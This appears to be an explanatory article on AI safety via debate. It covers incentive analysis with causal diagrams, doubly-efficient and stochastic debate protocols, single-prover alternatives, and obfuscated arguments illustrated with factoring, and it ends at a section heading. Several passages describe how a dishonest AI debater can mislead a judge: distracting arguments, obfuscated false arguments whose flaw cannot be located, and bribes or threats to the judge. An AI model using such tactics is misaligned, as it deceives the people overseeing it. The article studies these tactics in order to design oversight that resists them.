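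Some incentives are absent whatever numbers we assign to the diagram. Alice has no incentive to influence the question, because she can't affect it. She also has no incentive to influence Bob's reward, since no arrow leaves R₂ and changing it therefore can't help her win. In a zero-sum debate, Bob's loss is only a side effect of her winning.

### The opponent's statements

Alice can also affect the verdict by changing what Bob says. A path runs from A₁ to B₁, then to J and R₁, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on Bob's reply.

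For example, suppose Alice can raise either the passport problem or a far-fetched worry about volcanic ash. Bob's fixed policy is to answer the passport problem with his strongest case for Bali, and to spend his whole turn on volcanoes if Alice raises ash. Alice's chances of winning, again invented, are as follows.

| | Bob makes his strongest case | Bob talks about volcanoes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice raises the passport | 0.4 | 0.7 |
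| Alice raises ash | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Given Bob's policy, her chances are 0.4 if she raises the passport objection and 0.6 if she raises ash, so she raises ash. If she raised ash but Bob replied as he would to the passport objection, her chances would be 0.3. The difference between 0.6 and 0.3 gives her an instrumental control incentive on his reply. Ash is the worse argument in both columns, and she uses it only because it distracts him.

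Now suppose Bob learns to make his strongest case whatever Alice says. She can no longer influence his reply, so the incentive disappears, and she does better with the passport. The arrow from A₁ to B₁ is still correct, since Bob still hears her. Whether the incentive exists depends on which policy we hold fixed for Bob, and we can't tell from the graph which one training would produce. Carey points out that requiring the two policies to form a Nash equilibrium might rule out some incentives that the single-agent test admits. The test does not include that requirement.

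The information test also applies to Bob's side. Suppose he keeps private notes that affect only what he says. If Alice speaks last, the notes can affect the verdict only through statements she has already heard, so reading them has no value to her in any parameterisation. If Bob still has a turn left, the notes might help her anticipate it, and the graph admits positive value of information. Like the rest of the analysis, this assumes that Alice can work out everything that follows from what she has heard, which is false for debaters with limited computing power.

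### When a trained system counts as an agent

After training, users can take a debater's first answer and skip the debate. There is then no judge and no reward, so it isn't obvious why incentives on J should matter. In their 2019 survey, Everitt and colleagues answer by adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which we may treat a system as an agent pursuing a goal if doing so predicts its behaviour well, even if no physical part of it corresponds to the goal. They call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" in such cases, but argue that a trained system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward.

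This is a substantial assumption, because training could also produce a system with a different goal that coincided with winning debates during training but leads to other behaviour afterwards. The diagrams also rely on the assumption that the agent "knows" the set-up it faces, either because its designers built it for that set-up or because they trained it there.

The modeller also has to choose what counts as a decision. Carey describes a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. The same program can be drawn in two ways. If we draw it as an agent maximising the reward itself, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If we draw the agent as only the part that picks the highest estimate, its effect on the future state becomes a side effect, and the incentive disappears.

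Everitt and colleagues name several problems that tend to be overlooked when taking the intentional stance, including bounded rationality and inputs designed to exploit an imperfect system. In a diagram of the debate about primes, an arrow would run from Alice's counts to Bob's choice because he hears them. The arrow would be the same whether Bob can count the primes or has to guess which half to dispute, even though he is sure to catch a false total only if he can count them.

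### The judge as a parameter of the game

Kovařík and Carey analyse debate as a game without drawing a causal graph. Chance selects a state of the world, which both debaters see along with the question. They name their answers simultaneously, then take turns making arguments until a stopping rule ends the debate. The judge performs one experiment that reveals something about the world, and the debaters receive zero-sum payoffs. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome. A separate function, τ, measures how far that answer is from the truth.

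Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as a parameter of the game rather than a player. The judge determines the legal answers, the permitted arguments, the stopping rule, the choice of experiment and the payoffs, so changing the judge changes the game the debaters face. A judge who asks questions during the debate can instead be modelled as a chance player with a fixed strategy. The judge has no payoff to maximise in either case, so a Nash equilibrium places no requirement on the judge's behaviour. Similarly, J has no utility of its own in the 2019 diagram.

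Unlike the diagram, the game includes a measure of truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every Nash equilibrium leads to an answer with no error. They study this property in a toy version where the world is a list of features and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge starts with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly, but can hear only N arguments from each side. The game rewards debaters for giving answers closer than their opponent's to the judge's final estimate.

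Suppose the features are independent fair coin flips, the question is whether ten particular features all equal 1, and they do. A debater who wants a high estimate reveals as many of the ten as possible, and one who wants a low estimate reveals irrelevant features. If N is 10, the first debater can reveal all ten, and the judge correctly reaches an estimate of 1. If N is 5, five of the ten stay hidden, so the judge puts the probability that all ten equal 1 at (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Optimal debaters foresee this, so both answer 1/32 when the right answer is 1, even though neither has made a false statement about any feature and the judge has reasoned correctly.

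The diagrams for N = 5 and N = 10 differ only in the number of statements. In both, every argument has a path through the judge's estimate to the rewards, so the control test gives the same result even though only one of the debates reaches the truth.

The game leaves out some things that the diagram allows, such as bribing or threatening the judge. Kovařík and Carey mention that real debaters might do this, and that it could work even if they couldn't carry out the promise or threat, as long as the judge believed them. Their toy debaters can only reveal features, so they can't do either. In the 2019 diagram, a threat is a statement with the same arrow to J as a proof.

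## Doubly-efficient debate: honest debaters with limited computation

The 2018 theorem gives the honest debater unlimited computing power, so a debate protocol could satisfy it even if an honest AI system had to search through every possible solution to win. No real system could do this, and lying might take much less computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computation but not the dishonest debater's. It also replaces the 2018 theorem's judge, a fixed algorithm, with a verifier that can consult people, and it counts how often the verifier does so.

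### What the definition requires

The definition describes a debate protocol by three quantities: the time P an honest debater needs, the time V the verifier needs, and the number q of questions the verifier asks people. As before, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no".

- Completeness: if the right answer is "yes" and Alice plays honestly, she wins with probability at least c against every opponent.
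- Soundness: if the right answer is "no" and Bob plays honestly, any opponent in Alice's place wins with probability at most s.

Here c is above ½ and s is below ½. An honest debater follows the strategy the protocol prescribes, which takes time at most P. The opponent can be any program, however long it runs. A protocol is doubly efficient if P grows polynomially with the length n of the question, V grows at most linearly, and q grows more slowly than n, ideally staying constant.

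A protocol that meets this definition makes lying harder than refuting a lie, because the honest debater wins with limited computation even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation.

The new theorems cover a smaller class of questions than the 2018 theorem, which covers all of PSPACE. They apply to questions that people could settle without debate by checking every step of a polynomially long argument, and debate reduces the human effort this takes. The honest debater must also write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge, and that argument may be impractically long.

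### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement by an oracle, a black box that returns a yes-or-no answer in one step. For example, a researcher might give an AI system a plan for reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, with an instruction to leave out any study that has a clear methodological flaw. Deciding whether a flaw is clear requires judgement, so this step queries the oracle.

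A debater consults the oracle by having the AI system predict what a person would say, whereas the verifier's queries are put to an actual person by the trainers. Only the verifier's queries count towards q, because only they take up human time. In the version published the following year, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) stress that they do not assume the debaters report the oracle's answers honestly. They do assume that honest debaters can predict those answers very accurately, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems' abilities. The theorems also define correctness by the oracle's answers, even where people are systematically wrong.

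When someone uses the trained system, the debate still runs, but without human judges. The user accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

The oracle is also why the protocol needs two debaters. Without an oracle, one can be enough. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a single untrusted system, called a prover. Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any question in PSPACE, and has little chance of convincing it of a wrong one.

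However, Shamir's proof turns the question into arithmetic. True and false become 1 and 0, "x and y" becomes x × y, and the verifier tests the prover by asking for the resulting formula's value at numbers other than 0 and 1. This works for a known algorithm because every step can be translated into arithmetic. Nobody has such a translation for a person's judgment, and a person can't answer a question whose bits take values other than 0 and 1.

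IP = PSPACE can therefore fail once a black box (an oracle) is involved, and with a random oracle it fails with probability 1. The PCP theorem can fail too. It states that the solution to any NP problem can be encoded so that reading three randomly chosen bits usefully checks the whole solution.

The debate theorem relativises, meaning that it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. It holds because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one step, and the verifier then makes an ordinary query to the oracle.

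### Finding one bad passage in a contract

Suppose first that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A program checks a 1,000-passage contract by asking the oracle about each passage in turn, and returns "yes" if all are acceptable. A single passage can matter a great deal. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who gained enormous power through a few phrases in laws that New York's legislators passed without understanding their effect.

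Passage 617 of the 1,000-passage contract is bad, but Alice claims that the whole contract is fine. She says the program has found no fault after 500 passages, which is true, so Bob disputes the second half. She then says it has found no fault after 750, which is false, so Bob disputes passages 501 to 750. After ten rounds only passage 617 is left, and the verifier asks one person about it. The trainers need only this one real answer, although Bob has to predict the human answer for up to 1,000 passages.

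This is the halving method of the PSPACE theorem, applied to a computation short enough for an honest debater to run. For a program that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol has

P = O(T log T), V = O(S log T), q = O(1).

O(T log T) means at most some fixed multiple of T log T, and the O in these expressions does not refer to the oracle. Each honest debater does about as much work as running the program, times a factor of log T for keeping track of its place in memory. The verifier checks about log T descriptions of the memory, each of size S, and consults the oracle at most once. The honest debater always wins, so c = 1 and s = 0.

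In a second protocol, which uses cross-examination, Alice writes out the program's entire run, including the human answers. The verifier reads only the step that Bob points to and the parts of the transcript that this step uses. This takes time O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to the oracle, so the verifier's time no longer depends on the program's memory. The 2023 definition of cross-examination also lets a player question a copy of a debater that has not seen the earlier messages. With a language model, this only requires running the same model again without those messages.

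### When people give different answers

People often disagree, so the main theorem treats each of the oracle's answers as random, as if a randomly chosen person had given it. The program then has to give the right answer with probability above ⅔. In the new protocol, both debaters supply the randomness so that Alice can't choose it to suit herself, as she could in the 2018 protocol. Each of the program's T steps goes as follows.

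1. Alice states the probability, p̂, that the next bit is 1. If the step is a question to the oracle, p̂ is her prediction of the share of people who would answer "yes".
2. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. Neither copy sees the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
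4. Bob accepts the step or challenges it. A challenge ends the debate.

If Bob challenges a human answer, the verifier asks many people the question and compares the share who answer "yes" with p̂. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never challenges, the last bit is the verdict.

Suppose Alice predicts that 75 per cent of people would see a clear flaw in a caffeine study, and the copies supply 0.62 and 0.81. Their sum modulo 1 is 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the next bit is 1 and the program treats the study as flawed. If one of the two numbers is uniformly random and the other debater can't see or predict it, the result is also uniformly random, and the bit is 1 with probability p̂. But if Bob's copy knew that Alice's number was 0.62, it could answer 0.20, making the total 0.82 and the bit 0.

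With this protocol, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, however much computing power the opponent has. By a standard calculation, repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to roughly 99 per cent.

### Small errors in many answers

Alice can misstate each probability by a little without being caught, and over a long computation these errors may add up. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the program may be. A program is K-Lipschitz if replacing the oracle O with any other oracle O′ changes the program's output only slightly:

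|P(program returns "yes" with O) − P(program returns "yes" with O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of "yes" on any single question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. Small errors in each person's answer barely affect the average, but they make it hard to tell whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. With 1,000 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each answer, the odd-or-even result is wrong about 43 per cent of the time, so K is at least 432. They argue that there is little point in trying to do such a fragile computation accurately.

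This is convincing for odd and even but less so for contracts, the paper's own motivating example. The paper mentions misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Suppose everybody agrees that all 1,000 passages of the contract are good. If each answer instead had a 0.1 per cent chance of being "no", the probability that the program approves the contract would fall from 1 to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. That fall is about 632 times the change in each answer's probability, so K is at least 632. Asking several people about each passage and taking the majority answer would lower K, as long as people mostly agree.

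### How large a constant can be

For a K-Lipschitz program, the stochastic protocol has

P = O(K²T log T), V = O(K² + l log T), q = O(K²).

If K does not grow with T, neither does the number of human judgements, but it may still be very large. The proof sets d = 150K, rounded up, and the verifier takes 192d² ln 100 samples after a challenge. When K = 1, the protocol works with the following margins.

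| Quantity | Formula | Value for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error that an honest Alice must stay below | 1/(8d) | 1/1,200 |
| Gap at which the verifier sides with Bob | 1/(4d) | 1/600 |
| Gap at which an honest Bob challenges | 1/(2d) | 1/300 |
| Error that an honest Bob almost always catches | 3/(4d) | 1/200 |
| Human judgements after a challenge | 192d² ln 100 | about 19.9 million |

In the caffeine example, the verifier would ask 19.9 million people whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice would win only if between 74.83 and 75.17 per cent of them said it did.

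Without a debate, the trainers could run the program once with real people answering every question. That takes at most T judgements and gives the right answer with probability above ⅔. With these constants, the debate needs fewer judgements only if the program asks more than about 20 million questions. For the contract program, the protocol would sample about 8 trillion judgements, while asking about every passage would take 1,000.

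The numbers are this large partly because the proof uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper, would cut the figure for K = 1 to about 3.3 million. But the basic reason is that the verifier has to estimate a percentage very precisely, and making an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples. If the oracle is deterministic, the verifier needs only one answer from it.

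*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a version of the main theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers in doubt to trust the Lean constants. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it does not check the procedure in which the debaters generate them together. It also measures running time only by counting queries to the oracle. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

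### When Alice has to propose a solution

So far, everyone has known which program to run. A researcher might instead ask the AI system to devise the plan for the caffeine review, justify it and carry it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this case with a witness, a proposed solution that a program can check with the oracle's help. Alice states the witness, and the debate is then about the checking program's run. The verifier again needs at most one human answer if the oracle is deterministic, while the stochastic protocol and its K² scaling apply if it is random.

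If no acceptable solution exists, any witness Alice offers leads to a faulty step or an honest "no", which Bob can find in polynomial time. If a solution exists, the theorem guarantees Alice's success only once she has it, because her time limit covers defending the witness but not finding it.

The theorem also does not cover the earlier debate in which Alice denied that a network contained 300 mutual friends, because Bob would have to find the group himself.

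### Protocol rules as missing arrows

Several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules correspond to forbidding certain arrows in a causal graph, although they do not draw one. In the ordinary debate diagram, each statement has an arrow to every later statement. The stochastic protocol removes some of these arrows and adds human answers that have no arrows between them.

| Rule | Missing arrow | What the arrow would allow |
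|---|---|---|
| Each person answers independently | From one person's answer to another's | The first few answers could sway the rest, so a larger sample might not improve the estimate |
| Neither copy sees the other's random number | From either number to the other | A debater could choose the next bit |
| A copy does not see the earlier debate | From earlier statements to the copy's answer | A copy could adjust its answer to fit an earlier lie |

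The control test rules out an instrumental control incentive for Bob to influence Alice's random number through his own, because no path runs from his number to hers.

The missing arrows do not guarantee that the numbers or the answers are independent. People's answers can agree because of a common cause, such as a misleading headline they have all read. And if Alice's copy nearly always answers 0.37, training can produce a Bob who relies on that, even with no information link between the two numbers. This is an example of Carey's point that one player's policy may respond to another's in ways the arrows don't show.

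Bob's challenge works differently, because it selects which step reaches the judge. Every step Alice writes keeps its arrow to the verdict J in the graph, but once Bob names passage 617, the verdict depends on that passage and the human answer about it. Changing what Alice wrote about passage 12 then has no effect. The graph can't show this, because which steps matter depends on which one Bob chooses.

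The graph also has a path from Alice's transcript to Bob's challenge, then to J and her reward. It therefore admits an incentive for Alice to steer Bob towards a harmless step, as she did with volcanic ash. The complexity theorem supplies an honest policy for Bob that removes this incentive when the right answer is "no" and the oracle is deterministic. By soundness, Alice then loses whatever she writes, so she has no instrumental control incentive on Bob's challenge or on the verdict.

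### Must the debaters be equal, and one of them truthful?

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on three assumptions that may be unrealistic. The two AI systems must have the right incentives to debate, they must have the same computational abilities, and one of them must be truthful.

The definition of doubly-efficient debate lets the dishonest debater use unlimited computation against an honest debater with a fixed budget, so the two need not have equal abilities. The honest debater still needs a minimum level of ability, because an honest Bob must be able to run the program and predict human answers well enough to find a faulty step.

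The definition requires an honest strategy to exist and specifies how often that strategy wins, but it does not assume that either debater is truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate this as a zero-sum game for each question, in which a player's expected payoff is its probability of winning. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the debaters have reached a Nash equilibrium of the stochastic protocol. Alice must win with probability at least 3/5, because otherwise she would gain by switching to the honest strategy. The verdict is therefore right with at least that probability, even if some of what she says is false.

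The worry about incentives is harder to answer because, although the zero-sum rewards favour the honest strategy, training still has to produce it. If Alice submits a false transcript and Bob has not learned to find the faulty step, the verifier may accept a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this condition explicitly, writing that the outcome should be an honest debater "if training succeeds".

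### One prover instead of two debaters

Chen and colleagues propose removing the opponent and study interactive proofs in which a single prover runs in polynomial time and a much faster verifier consults the oracle only a few times. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that this can't work for every computation. In the contract example, one bad passage changes the answer, so without Bob to point to passage 617, the verifier would have to check nearly all the passages.

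Verification with one prover can work if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In one protocol, the prover first commits to a complete list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint, which prevents it from altering the list later. It then proves that the program returns "yes" when run with those answers. Finally, the verifier picks random entries from the list and checks them with the oracle.

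Suppose ε is 1 per cent. If at most 1 per cent of the listed answers are wrong, the output is still right. If more are wrong, 459 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The number of checks grows with 1/ε but not with the length of the computation.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. This would not be enough for the contract, because changing only about one in 2,000 of all the answers can reverse the majority on one passage out of 1,000. The verifier would therefore need thousands of checks, compared with one in deterministic debate.

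The cryptographic protocol is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues give another version that is secure against provers with unlimited computation, but it needs more oracle queries when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Their other approach drops robustness and assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier checks them against the oracle at a single random point. This is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. One can put even a database as large as the web into this form, but human judgement raises the same difficulty as in Shamir's proof, because the verifier would have to ask a person about a point that corresponds to no real question.

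Where a single-prover protocol applies, soundness does not depend on equilibrium play. The verifier rejects a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does within its computing limit, whereas in a debate a false claim may succeed if Bob plays badly.

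## A false claim about prime factors, seen in both kinds of model

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the honest debater can write out the whole argument. Alice could avoid this by splitting a claim into parts and defending only the part Bob disputes, as she did when she miscounted the primes below 16. Bob caught her because he could count the primes in each half. With a harder claim, he may know that Alice is wrong without knowing which half to dispute.

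*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from number theory. Someone multiplies two large random primes to get N and keeps the primes secret. Alice says that N has no factors apart from 1 and itself. She splits the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. When Bob disputes an interval, she splits it in the same way, and this repeats until a single number is left. The verifier then checks whether that number divides N.

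Both debaters can quickly find out that the claim is false. Fermat showed that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime. The calculation takes about a dozen squarings and doesn't reveal the factors, which are 83 and 97. Some composite numbers pass this check, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller–Rabin test, a refinement that tries several random bases in place of 2. A composite number passes with a random base at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes with 20 of them is below one in a trillion.

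### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a published challenge number of 2,048 bits, or 617 digits. Its smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so 1,024 halvings narrow the range to one number. If Bob guesses at each split, his chance of ending on the factor is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either, because she only has to cut ranges in half to keep up her lie.

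The example needs a number this large because the record for factoring keeps rising. It reached 896 bits in September 2026, the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit numbers, but Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. The tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December. However, nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers of this size.

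Alice's case is an obfuscated argument, meaning that it is false and both debaters know it contains a flaw, but neither can find the flaw efficiently. The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob could factor N. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice would need a line for each possible factor of RSA-2048, or about 10³⁰⁸ lines, so she could never submit the argument.

### Physics debates between people

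Irving and others saw early on that good play in a debate might take too much computation. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this problem had appeared in practice. When people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

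The recipe starts with a false answer. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer. In an exact version in formal logic, Alice picks a statement S that nobody in the debate can settle, and asserts both "S" and "if S, then my answer". Because her answer is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the second if S is true and the first if it isn't. Bob can't tell which to dispute without settling S.

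Alice can defend each of her two claims in the same way, with a new statement for each, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and checking one at random finds the false one less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

The judge can't reject an argument just because Bob says it has a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say this about an honest argument. Suppose an honest debater argues that RSA-2048 is composite and supplies a proof that the primality test works. The opponent can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, without knowing which. If the judge checks steps at random, every step checked in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step checked in the obfuscated one.

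Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be easy to find, so not finding one is evidence that the proof is correct. Failing to find a factor means little because factors are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were also long, and one had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single small claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

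This evidence comes from a small group of people and one subject, and the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, it makes the problem harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of cryptography. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which falls far short of the hope of settling everything in PSPACE. MA is a class like NP, except that the algorithm checking the written proof can use randomness.

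### What the causal game predicts

In the causal-game version of the factoring debate, the number N replaces the question. Bob observes N and each of Alice's splits before he responds.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define a policy as any function from what an agent observes, plus some randomness, to its choice. One such function takes N and a list of intervals and returns an interval that contains a factor. Nobody knows how to compute it quickly for numbers like RSA-2048, but it still counts as a policy because the definition only requires that the function exist. With this policy, Bob defeats every false claim that N is prime, so in a Nash equilibrium he wins whenever Alice makes one.

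The causal game thus predicts that the honest debater will win, as the 2018 theorem does and for the same reason. It predicts this for both 8,051 and RSA-2048. A real Bob could find the factor 83 by hand, but he would almost certainly lose a debate about RSA-2048.

### An illustration: what is it worth to see the factor?

The same gap affects the test for value of information. In an invented example, an agent observes N and has to name a factor of it. Its answer is D, and its utility U is 1 if D is a factor of N other than 1 and N, and 0 otherwise. F is the smallest prime factor of N. The graph has arrows from N to F, from N to D, from N to U and from D to U. F needs no arrow to U, because N and D already determine U.

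To test whether F has value of information, we add a link from F to D and look for an open path between F and U, given N and D. All four paths are blocked.

| Path | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| F ← N → U | N, a known common cause |
| F ← N → D → U | N, a known common cause |
| F → D → U | D, a known link in a chain |
| F → D ← N → U | N, a known common cause (D, a known common effect, doesn't block it) |

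So F has no value of information. We can also see this without the graph. Write F = f(N), and take any policy π(N, F) that uses both. Now define a policy that uses N alone:

π′(N) = π(N, f(N)).

It gives the same answer as π for every N, so it earns the same utility. Showing the agent F therefore can't raise the highest utility the agent can achieve.

The argument assumes that the agent can use π′, which requires calculating f(N). But an agent might be able to use N only for trial division, with time for ten divisions before it must answer. To this agent, the smaller factor is equally likely to be any of the 24 primes below 90. It can test ten of them and, if all ten fail, guess one of the other 14. Its expected utility is 10/24 + 14/24 × 1/14 = 11/24, or about 0.46. If it sees F, it gets 1. Seeing F is therefore worth 13/24, or about 0.54, although the graph implies that it is worth nothing.

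If N = 8,051, an agent that tries the first ten primes, from 2 to 29, finds no factor and then has a 1 in 14 chance of guessing 83. An agent that sees F = 83 can answer immediately.

Halpern and Pass (2011) give a similar example in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. A safe with a 40-digit binary combination contains a secret number worth a million dollars to whoever learns it. People would pay for the first 20 digits of the combination, because they reduce the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. Halpern and Pass call this the value of computational information. By the usual calculation, the 20 digits are worth nothing, since they don't make any value of the secret number more likely.

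Shannon's information theory also ignores how long a calculation takes. By his measure, a deterministic calculation can never add information, so F adds nothing to N. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses pseudorandom generators to explain how such a calculation can add a great deal of information for an observer with limited time. These programs stretch a short random seed into a long string that such an observer can't distinguish from a truly random one.

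### Control does not depend on computing power

The control test doesn't have this weakness. Everitt and colleagues' proof that a missing path rules out an incentive holds for any policy, good or bad, so it still holds if we allow only policies that are easy to compute. But their result about information compares the best policy with the link to the best policy without it, so it depends on which policies the agent can use.

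In the causal graph of the factoring debate, no path runs from Alice's statements to N or its factors. So however much computing power she has, she can't move a factor out of the interval Bob is about to dispute. This assumes the graph is right, and a more capable Alice might find a way to influence something the modeller thought she couldn't.

The other half of the control test still holds too, because the example that proves it only requires the agent to choose between 0 and 1, which even a very limited agent can do.

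### Restricting the policies an agent may use

An obvious repair is to allow only policies that the agent could carry out, such as those a program can compute within a fixed number of steps. Halpern and Pass develop a general version in which the agent chooses a program M rather than an action. The program's expected utility is

Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, cost of M),

where s is the state of the world and t is what the agent observes. The cost can be running time, memory, the size of the program or even the difficulty of finding it.

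With this repair, F can have value, as it should, but the graphical test can no longer rule out value of information. In the illustration, the value of seeing F rose from 0 to 13/24 while the graph stayed the same. To rule out value of information for a limited agent, we would have to know that the agent can calculate F from N or do just as well without F. The graph doesn't contain this information, so the modeller has to get it from complexity theory.

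A limit on running time also means little for a single question. A program that prints "83" factors 8,051 very quickly, and an equally simple program prints a factor of RSA-2048, though finding that program is hard. The limit therefore has to apply across many possible values of N, which is why complexity theorists study families of questions. Alternatively, the modeller can count the difficulty of finding a program along with its running time, but then has to put a number on that difficulty.

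The agent's beliefs also become harder to describe. To choose a program, it needs beliefs about how long each one will run and whether the answer will be right. These are mathematical facts that the agent can be unsure of, so Halpern and Pass have to include "impossible" states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. In the factoring debate, Bob may think the smaller factor is equally likely to be in either half of the range. But once N is known, a causal model that calculates F from N assigns probability 1 to the half that contains F and 0 to the other.

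Alternatively, the modeller could keep unrestricted policies and hide N from Bob, showing him only the result of the primality test. This opens the path F ← N → U, and the graph correctly admits value of information for F. But Bob then couldn't even check whether 83 divides 8,051. The modeller would also have to decide in advance what Bob can and can't work out, which is what we wanted to learn from the analysis.

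Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the first repair. They include the strategies available to each debater in their definition of a debate protocol, and use that definition to analyse a new protocol in which Bob can win without finding the flaw.

### Not knowing and not being able to compute

In the factoring debate, Bob has all the information he needs and lacks only computing power. In the holiday debate, he needed to know how long the expedited passport service takes, which he could not have computed. A causal diagram easily represents this second kind of ignorance by leaving out an information link.

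Some work with causal diagrams explicitly leaves out limits on computation. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether training can make an AI system report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. They note that one agent may reason better than another because it has more computing power, but they assume that all agents make optimal use of their models of the world. In one example, a drone and a human receive the same laser-scanner data, but only the drone can interpret it. They attribute such differences to the AI having learned a better model. That explanation doesn't work for the factoring debate, because Alice and Bob may both understand arithmetic perfectly.

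In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system's advantage over people is likely to come more from facts it has learned than from computation. They expect that even superhuman systems won't solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve a hard problem, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

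Factoring 8,051 is a small example of how knowledge can replace computation. Someone who has learned that its factors are close together can skip the trial divisions. The next square above 8,051 is 90² = 8,100, and the difference is 49, or 7². So 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

This doesn't eliminate obfuscated arguments, because they arise when a debater can recognise that a conclusion is false but can't locate the error. That can happen without an AI system having any advantage over people, as it did in the physics experiments, where the debaters were human. Learning may even widen the gap between the two abilities. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justifiably confident in an answer through long experience with similar problems, yet be unable to support it with steps a layperson could check. An expert Bob might recognise Alice's conclusion as false in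 this way and still not know which step to dispute.

Lechner and colleagues also drop the earlier theorems' shared assumption that the debaters know how the verifier will judge. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. For each one, the first debater proposes an answer, the two debate it, and both see the verdict, but nobody tells them the correct answer. They know only that the verifier belongs to a certain class and must learn the rest from its verdicts. In a causal diagram, we could represent the verifier's identity as a chance node with arrows to the verdicts and no link to the debaters. The information test would then give the correct result, that the debaters might gain by observing that node.

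Competition can be a disadvantage under these conditions. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating opponent still raises objections, but chooses them to help the verifier reach the right conclusion.

A single wrong verdict in a debate can also lead to several mistakes. For any fixed number d above 1, there are learning problems in which the best cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but all debaters can be forced to make roughly d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, 100 wrong labels would lead to about 100 mistakes plus a smaller term.

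## Prover-estimator debate: winning without finding the flaw

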